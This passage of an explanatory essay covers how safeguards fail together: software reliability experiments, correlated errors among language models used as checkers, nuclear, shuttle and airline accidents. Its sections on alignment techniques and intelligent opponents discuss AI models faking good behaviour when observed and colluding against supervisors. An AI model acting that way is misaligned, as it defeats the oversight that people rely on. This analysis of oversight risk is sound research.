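Passing tests makes the worst case less severe, because it rules out a system that always fails. Zhao's *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* explores combining test results with a judgement about whether the system contains any relevant errors. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a program has no errors, and it passes 4,600 realistic tests. The most worrying error would then be one that causes a failure about once in 4,400 uses, because a more frequent error would probably have shown up in the tests and a rarer one would be less likely to cause a failure on the next use. Even in this worst case, the chance that the program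 fails on its next use is only about one in 117,000.

The tests alone could not support that figure, so it depends on the initial 90% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development method by its record. If all n of the method's earlier products met the requirement, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, or about 92%, so a confidence of 90% is not unreasonable if the new project closely resembles the old ones. But if the requirement is freedom from error, applying the rule requires knowing that the ten earlier products had no errors.

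The same idea can make it legitimate to multiply probabilities for two different safeguards. Suppose a complicated shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and its backup is so simple that there is only a 1% chance that it contains any error. If we pessimistically assume that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does, they fail together with probability

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

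This calculation avoids Eckhardt and Lee's problem of situations that are hard for both systems, because whether the backup contains an error does not depend on which emergency occurs.

The two estimates can still be wrong for a shared reason. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mistake in the requirements makes the backup useless and causes the main system to fail once in 100 demands. This adds another 1 in 100,000 to the probability that both fail, which doubles the total. Tests based on the same requirements could miss such a mistake, so someone would have to check the requirements themselves to rule it out.

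## Experiments and analyses testing whether separate safeguards fail separately

Reliability models show how much shared failures could matter, but researchers have to measure how often they happen. The best-known measurement comes from software, because researchers can have many people write the same program and then run every version on the same inputs. Researchers have recently made similar measurements on AI models, which developers now often use to check other models' work.

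### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, uses separately written programs as backups for one another. The programs usually vote, and they bring the greatest benefit only if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for independent failure in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

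Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification, which the researchers had cleared of ambiguities after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

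The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed. The researchers estimated that a million of these unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of use.

The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. The average was about seven failures in 10,000. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate

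P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

If the 27 programs failed independently, the probability that none would fail on a given input would be (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), where pᵢ is the probability that program i fails. Two or more programs should then have failed on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

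The difference is even greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would predict less than one, and eight failed together on two inputs. Programs from different sites also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs each failed on all 71.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. For example, some students used angles to check whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at the end, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

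Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times. The researchers later found that seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs can also make both fail on the same input.

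These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for almost everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch individual slips but leave common misconceptions in place.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the study along with several of his former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered their main objections:

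- The critics blamed the result on a casual programming process and on having only 200 tests. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement. Their programs also failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.
- The critics called the problem too small to allow real diversity, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems were tiny by industrial standards. They added that the longer specification told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for diversity.
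- The critics said they had obtained different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before their programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and they could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested this statistically.

The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The NASA group also found that failures were not independent. This seems to show that independence can't be assumed, but not how much overlap to expect in other software. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the assumption failed for the particular problem in their experiment.

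Their reply also includes evidence that diversity helps. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs that voted. In the NASA project, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. If the programs had failed independently, the 0.0007 rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, so voting helped a great deal but much less than the assumption of independence predicts.

Defence in depth usually needs only one safeguard to work, so pairs of programs are a closer comparison. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. A second program would therefore have caught about 98% of the first one's failures, compared with 99.95% if failures had been independent. This backup would have been good enough if failure had to be 50 times less likely, but far from sufficient if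 it had to be 2,000 times less likely.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming never became common outside safety-critical systems, mainly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again now that AI has made programs much cheaper to write.

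For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write programs to the 1986 specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. On a million new random tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

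The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs combined different AI systems or different programming languages. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

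Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. More than half of all the single-program failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was therefore very good at overruling one bad program but did much less about the geometrical mistake, because two programs that shared the mistake outvoted the third.

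### How often language models share mistakes

When one language model checks another, it can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs of models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

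Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but models from different companies sometimes did too. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. This weakens the inference that the models resemble each other internally, but a plausible mistake that both models make still gets past a checker.

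Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore have the same result, right or wrong, on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually have the same result on 91%, the adjusted score is

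(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

This measure, called error consistency, is 0 when models overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they overlap completely. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas Goel and colleagues' own measure counts only identical answers. With four options, two independent models would choose the same wrong answer on only a third of 1% of questions, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 81.3%. Their measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Two models that give an answer probabilities of 51% and 49% therefore count as very similar, even if this difference changes which answer each one ranks first.

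### Whether stronger models overlap more

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then used their measure to compare each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, including when the models come from different companies and have different architectures.

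More overlap does not necessarily mean more joint failures, because stronger models make fewer mistakes to begin with. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that separates the two effects. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

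If two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on about 13%. If two stronger models are each wrong on 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on only 5.5%. The stronger pair is safer overall, but its second model is a less useful check because it shares 55% of the first model's errors, compared with 44% for the weak pair.

The formula also helps explain why choosing models from different families may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true, taking the judgments both from the models' written answers and from simple classifiers trained on their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from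 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers the joint error rate to 6.8%. Individual pairs in the study jointly accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so measuring particular pairs would be a better way to find a reliable check than choosing models by company.

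Such measurements usually require an answer key, which people don't have when they most need the check. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking each model about two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test cannot detect a shared error when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers look as consistent as those of two models that are right.

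### Larger panels

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each was wrong on about a third of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item, but all nine were wrong on 51.

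Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with this correlation could never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation. This makes the exact error rates less worrying, but the judges are still not independent.

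Models' errors also overlap when they estimate numbers rather than choose from a few fixed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Removing questions with suspect answers changed the shared errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

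Knowing the correlation between every pair of safeguards is not enough to work out how often they all fail together. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Safeguard A fails if the first coin lands heads, B fails if the second lands heads, and C fails if the coins match. Each fails half the time, and any two of them fail independently. All three fail together whenever both coins land heads, which happens one time in four, rather than the one time in eight we would expect if all three were independent. If C instead failed when the coins differed, each pair would still be independent, but the three would never all fail together.

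Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real data. All 67 language models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.1%. With so few cases, Chen could only place the true rate between 3% and 8%. The gap grew with the number of language models, because under the statistical model a larger group almost always includes one that succeeds.

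Question format also matters. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the answer options from some of the questions, and on ten out of 79, every model tested was wrong. With four options and dozens of models, one will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more reliable than it is.

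### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

All these studies measure errors on tasks with known answers. Nobody can yet measure how often techniques for keeping very capable AI safe would fail together, so Dung and Mai reason about the conditions under which each technique could fail. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted the language of defence in depth, which makes weaknesses shared by several techniques especially important.

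They consider seven alignment techniques, meaning ways to make an AI system act as people intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
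- Representation engineering: researchers find internal activity linked to traits such as honesty, and modify it.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into easier ones for AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined results.

In the table, a cross means a technique has a real chance of failing under that condition, a dash means the condition is not a particular problem for it, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear.

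| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the extra cost of safety | – | – | – | ? | – | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | – | – |
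| AI systems collude | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes wider misbehaviour | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Safety training has dangerous effects in new situations | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback shares five of them. All three are relatively cheap and fit how developers already train models, so they are easy to combine, but combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering look more independent because they clearly share only the last weakness. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, although it is uncertain whether debate works in practice.

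Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no crosses in common in the table. But the full version of Scientist AI requires a new way of training, and it is unclear whether it can be combined with existing methods. Its high cost may also keep companies from using it. Iterated amplification does well in the table, but Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that AIs working on separate parts of a task could deceive people or collude, which makes two of its dashes doubtful.

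The table compares the conditions under which techniques fail, but it doesn't give the probability of each condition or the probability that two techniques would both fail if it occurred. The same two crosses can therefore represent different levels of risk. Suppose a condition has a 1% chance of occurring. It adds one percentage point to the chance of joint failure if it would certainly defeat both techniques, but only one hundredth of a percentage point if each technique would independently fail 10% of the time under that condition.

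Techniques without a shared cross can also fail together, because the conditions may be linked. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could make answers harder to judge and deception more likely. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are their own judgements. The analysis is more useful for deciding which combinations to study than for estimating how safe any of them would be.

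### Safeguards against an intelligent opponent

Statistics about accidents may not predict how often safeguards fail against someone trying to defeat them. In the Swiss cheese model, the holes in the safeguards line up by chance, but an attacker can search for a place where they line up and needs to find only one, however rare.

In the earlier example, two safeguards each fail half the time in the hardest 1% of situations and once in 1,000 times otherwise. In ordinary use, both fail together about once in 400 times. An opponent who could always create a hard situation would get past both one time in four, because the average over ordinary situations would no longer apply. Similarly, two or more of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on only 0.13% of random inputs, but anyone who knew one of those inputs could have made the same programs fail every time.

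Even if three safeguards fail independently, and all fail together in only one attempt in a million, an opponent who could try a million times, with the same chance each time, would probably succeed at least once.

This objection limits what testing can show. A million random tests without a joint failure would be good evidence that accidents rarely defeat every safeguard, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards share no weakness, because an opponent might find one that random tests would almost never reach.

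Layers can still help against an opponent, because real opponents have limited time and knowledge, and a failed attempt may expose them. Being able to choose the situation does not help an opponent if no situation defeats every safeguard, so it is still worth having safeguards with different weaknesses. Their protection depends mostly on whether those weaknesses overlap anywhere and how hard the overlap is to find, and less on how often ordinary use reaches it. An opponent who can choose the situation should usually do at least as well as chance, so safeguards that already fail together too often by accident are not good enough against an opponent either. However, a low accident rate does not show that safeguards are good enough against an opponent.

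With advanced AI, the opponent could be the system people are trying to control. Two of the conditions in Dung and Mai's table, faked good behaviour and collusion, involve this kind of opponent. A model that behaved well whenever it was likely to be observed could pass several otherwise unrelated checks if they all relied on its observed behaviour. Two models could make completely different mistakes on test questions and still cooperate against the people supervising them. Studies of error overlap don't measure that risk, because they compare the answers models give separately to the same questions.

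## What accident investigations and operating records show

Researchers can measure only the shared failures they think to test for. Accident investigators start from an actual failure and trace its causes, often in a system that its designers thought had several layers of protection. Their reports show in detail how safeguards fail together, but to find out how often this happens, we also need records of the many occasions when nothing went badly wrong.

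### Backup power at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. Their fuel kept producing heat, so the plant still needed electricity to cool it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, brought together about 180 experts to reconstruct the accident in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

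The earthquake cut off grid power by damaging lines and substations, and the plant's backup diesel generators started in all six units. The tsunami arrived about 40 minutes later. Sea walls held back the first wave, but the second, about ten minutes later, reached 14 to 15 metres and flooded the site. The water wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling water to ten of the 13 generators. The other three were air-cooled and stayed dry, but the basement switchgear that carried power from two of them flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working.

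Each unit's last source of power was a set of batteries that should have lasted eight hours. Water reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and those units lost power within about 15 minutes. Operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level in the reactors. Unit 3 still had battery power, and a steam-driven pump cooled its fuel for about 20 hours, but workers could not establish lasting cooling in time. The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3.

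One earthquake disabled the grid and caused the tsunami that disabled the generators and the batteries, so the three apparently separate layers failed from a single cause. The plant's tsunami defences depended on estimates of wave height, and those estimates changed a great deal over the years.

| Estimate | Tsunami height |
|---|---|
| Original design, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
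| Sea walls | 5.5 m |
| Reassessment in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m |
| Actual wave | 14–15 m |

A trial calculation put the possible tsunami height at Fukushima at 15 metres, far above both the plant operator TEPCO's estimate of 6.1 metres and the design height of 5.7 metres given by an IAEA mission in 2011. The calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, although the historical record contained no such earthquake there. TEPCO and the Japanese regulator decided that the result needed more study, which was still under way when the tsunami struck. TEPCO had raised some pump motors in response to the 6.1-metre estimate but made no changes to the plant in response to the 15-metre one.

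This resembles the earlier example of three flood barriers that all relied on one estimate of the load. The shaking was also stronger than the plant's designers had expected, but the plant withstood it much better because they had allowed a generous safety margin for earthquakes and no comparable margin for floods. TEPCO could have protected the generators and switchgear from water without first determining how high a wave might be.

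### Two seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap at each joint. Gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap, and the second ring was a backup.

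The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the problem with the booster joint had appeared in a 1977 test. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but the metal bent the other way and the gap opened. This could pull the metal away from the second sealing ring, which then couldn't seal the joint if the first ring failed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the first ring as a single point of failure, and three months later it waived its rule requiring a backup. Long afterwards, some documents still described the joint as having a backup.

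Cold weather weakened both rings at once. As the pressure rose, the gap widened by about 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 inches at the second within 0.6 seconds. The squeezed rubber had to spring back fast enough to fill the gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The Presidential Commission estimated that the joint was at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). In small-scale tests with a starting gap like Challenger's, the rings failed to seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F or above.

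Ice may also have contributed by pushing the second ring out of place. About seven inches of rain had fallen while the shuttle stood on the launch pad, and water could have frozen in the joint. A U.S. House committee concluded that either ice or the combination of joint movement and stiff rubber had unseated the ring.

Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers reversed that advice over their engineers' objections. According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation.

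Flights before the Challenger accident suggested that cold was dangerous. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 previous shuttle missions. The joints between booster segments showed damage or overheating on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so anyone who left out the warm flights with undamaged joints could easily miss the pattern.

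### A false safety factor and two estimates of risk

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, looked into why NASA had kept flying with damaged seals. He explains in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that hot gas had burned into a ring on an earlier flight, to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

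Feynman replied that if the expected load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. The O-rings were never supposed to erode either. Nobody understood why the damage varied so much between flights, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

Another calculation left even less room for error. Thiokol estimated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in a laboratory test, a ratio of 1.06. Feynman noted that some of the data used to build the erosion model differed from the model's predictions by a factor of two.

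In July 1985, six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers about a joint near a booster's nozzle. His memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, reported that the first ring there had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second. If the same thing happened in a joint between segments, he wrote, the joint's success would be "a jump ball".

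Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets was much closer to the engineers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought that a mature design built with special care might fail less than once in 100 flights, but probably could not reach one in 1,000.

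Scientific American gives the shuttle's final record as 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster, or about one in 68. Two losses are too few to establish the rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 550 to one in 20. But they are enough to reject the managers' figure of one in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million, compared with about 39% at a risk of one in 100.

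The risk also changed as NASA modified the shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA drew on 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. According to collectSPACE, a space-history website, a NASA study put the risk at one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger was about 7%. NASA may have been very lucky, or its later estimates may be too high. Either way, 24 successful flights were poor evidence that the risk was as low as one in 100,000.

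### Three engines and one missing part

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people aboard. The plane had three engines and could fly safely on two. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight in *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984).

Each engine had a magnetic probe in its oil line to catch metal fragments, which are an early sign of wear. Each probe had two rubber seals, either of which could keep the oil in by itself. The night before the flight, one mechanic replaced the probes in engines 1 and 3 while a second mechanic replaced the one in engine 2. They normally collected probes from the foreman's office with the seals already fitted. That night the office had none, so one mechanic fetched three from the stockroom. These came in sealed packages with tags marking them as serviceable, but they had no rubber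 seals, and neither mechanic checked for them.

The mechanics then turned each engine over for about ten seconds and saw no leaks, but Eastern's later tests showed that a leak would take about 20 seconds to appear. The second mechanic, the second seal and the leak check were all possible safeguards against a single mistake, and none of them stopped it.

About 20 minutes into the flight, a warning light showed low oil pressure in engine 2. The captain shut it down and turned back towards Miami. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew suspected the gauges were faulty, since the captain thought the odds of all three engines running out of oil at once were "one in millions". Engine 3 then failed, followed by engine 1. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew managed to restart engine 2. They landed, and nobody was hurt. Engine 2 could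 still run because the captain had shut it down early, but it was close to failing by the time they landed.

The captain's estimate would have been far too high if the engines had failed independently. Eastern had replaced more than 100,000 probes since October 1981, and the NTSB lists 11 earlier incidents in that period, or about one for every 9,000 replacements. At that rate, three independent incidents would occur together about once in 700 billion sets of three replacements. But once the stockroom had supplied three probes without seals to mechanics who assumed the seals were there, all three engines were almost certain to leak.

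Eastern and its regulator had treated the earlier incidents as individual mechanics' mistakes. After flight 855, Eastern supplied the seals in separate packages and required a leak check of at least 30 seconds. Airlines can also service the engines on different nights, so that a repeated mistake shows up while the other engines still work. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from an airport now generally avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

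### What accident files leave out

If a main pump fails 1,000 times and its backup takes over 990 times, investigators will probably study only the other ten cases. The backup failed in all ten, even though it works 99% of the time. Accident files over-represent failures, so they can't show how often a safeguard works.

Even at Fukushima, some safeguards worked. The surviving generator at Unit 6 also powered equipment at Unit 5, through a connection TEPCO installed nearly a decade earlier, and neither reactor melted. Four other nuclear plants along the coast shut down safely. The owner of one, Onagawa, had built the main site nearly 15 metres above sea level, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres.

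In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, but operators kept the reactor's fuel under water with a pump meant for another purpose. Four years later, about half of one reactor's fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

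The shuttle's safeguards also had successes. Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* mentions a launch on which only half the explosive charges that release the vehicle from the pad went off, and calls it "a testament for redundancy". During another ascent, in 1985, an engine shut down, but the shuttle still reached orbit.

Officials had also treated eroded O-rings as a success because the joints held. But NASA had not designed the rings to erode, whereas it had designed the release system to work with half its charges. A near miss is good evidence for a backup if the backup worked as designed, but it is mainly evidence of danger if nobody understands why the system survived.

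### Counting shared failures

Databases of equipment failures reduce the selection problem because they include events that harmed nobody. Idaho National Laboratory keeps one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and uses it to estimate how often pumps, valves and generators at American nuclear plants fail together. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes how analysts search plant owners' event reports and equipment records for failures with a shared cause. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs a similar exchange so that its members can learn from one another's events.

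The share of failures that have a common cause varies by component and type of failure. American estimates for pairs of components are typically a few per cent, with some below 1% and others around 10%. In many recorded events, part of the group kept working or was only weakened. In the earlier beta-factor example, a share of only 3% made joint failure four times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

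The percentage also depends on what analysts count. Suppose records of paired pumps contain 97 events in which one pump failed and three in which both did. Shared failures then make up 3% of the events but about 6% of the individual pump failures (six of 103). Partial failures require more judgement. If one pump stops and an inspector finds the other badly worn, analysts have to decide how close the second came to failing and whether the same cause affected both.

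When records for one type of component are thin, analysts start with a general estimate based on many types of equipment and adjust it with the specific data they have. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides such general estimates. Suppose the general estimate is that 3% of failures have a shared cause, and analysts give it as much weight as 100 events. If none of 30 failures of a new valve has a shared cause, the revised estimate is 3/130, or about 2.3%. This is more sensible than concluding that the risk is zero, but it assumes that the new valve resembles the old equipment.

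Including older records adds cases, but the equipment and maintenance they describe may have changed since. The laboratory used only the latest 15 years of data for its 2020 estimates. The NRC has also studied shared failures of emergency diesel generators from 1980 to 2000 to learn why and how often they happen.

Analysts usually model floods, fires and earthquakes separately and use these databases for the remaining shared causes of failure, such as a bad batch of parts or a faulty maintenance procedure. A low percentage in the databases therefore does not mean that the risk from a tsunami is low, and it does not account for a flood that analysts left out of the separate model.

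### How often reactors melt down

The frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, tests how well all the safeguards work together. In 1975, a major American study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Reactors worldwide have now operated for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one core melt. The actual number depends on which events are counted.

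| What counts | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Also early and experimental reactors, and partial melts | about 12 | 1 in 1,700 |

The last row is the least exact, because the usual total of reactor-years leaves out some early reactors. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives a better idea of the damage, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima had a common cause, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

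Three accidents are consistent with a wide range of rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300 per reactor-year, which includes the 1975 prediction. If that prediction were correct, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. A rate of one in 100,000 fits much worse, since the chance would then be only about one in 900.

In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting counted four core melts in 14,816 reactor-years, or one in 3,704. They found little or no sign that the industry had become safer by learning from accidents. With so few accidents, though, even a substantial improvement could be hard to detect. Reactors ran for more than 6,000 reactor-years after Fukushima without another core melt, but there would have been roughly a 30% chance of that even if the earlier rate of three accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years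 had continued.

The 1975 study examined two American plants, which also differed in design from the Chernobyl reactor. That reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. Including Chernobyl therefore makes more sense when estimating the world's past accident rate than when predicting the safety of a new American reactor. Designers of some new reactors predict less than one core melt per million reactor-years. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about three million reactor-years without a core melt, so for now the claim depends mostly on models.

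The Fukushima accident is a reason to doubt such models. The IAEA found that the plant's risk assessments had left out flooding inside the buildings and used optimistic assumptions about how people would perform in an emergency. This was an argument failure because the total omitted an important route to disaster, however accurate the other numbers were.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

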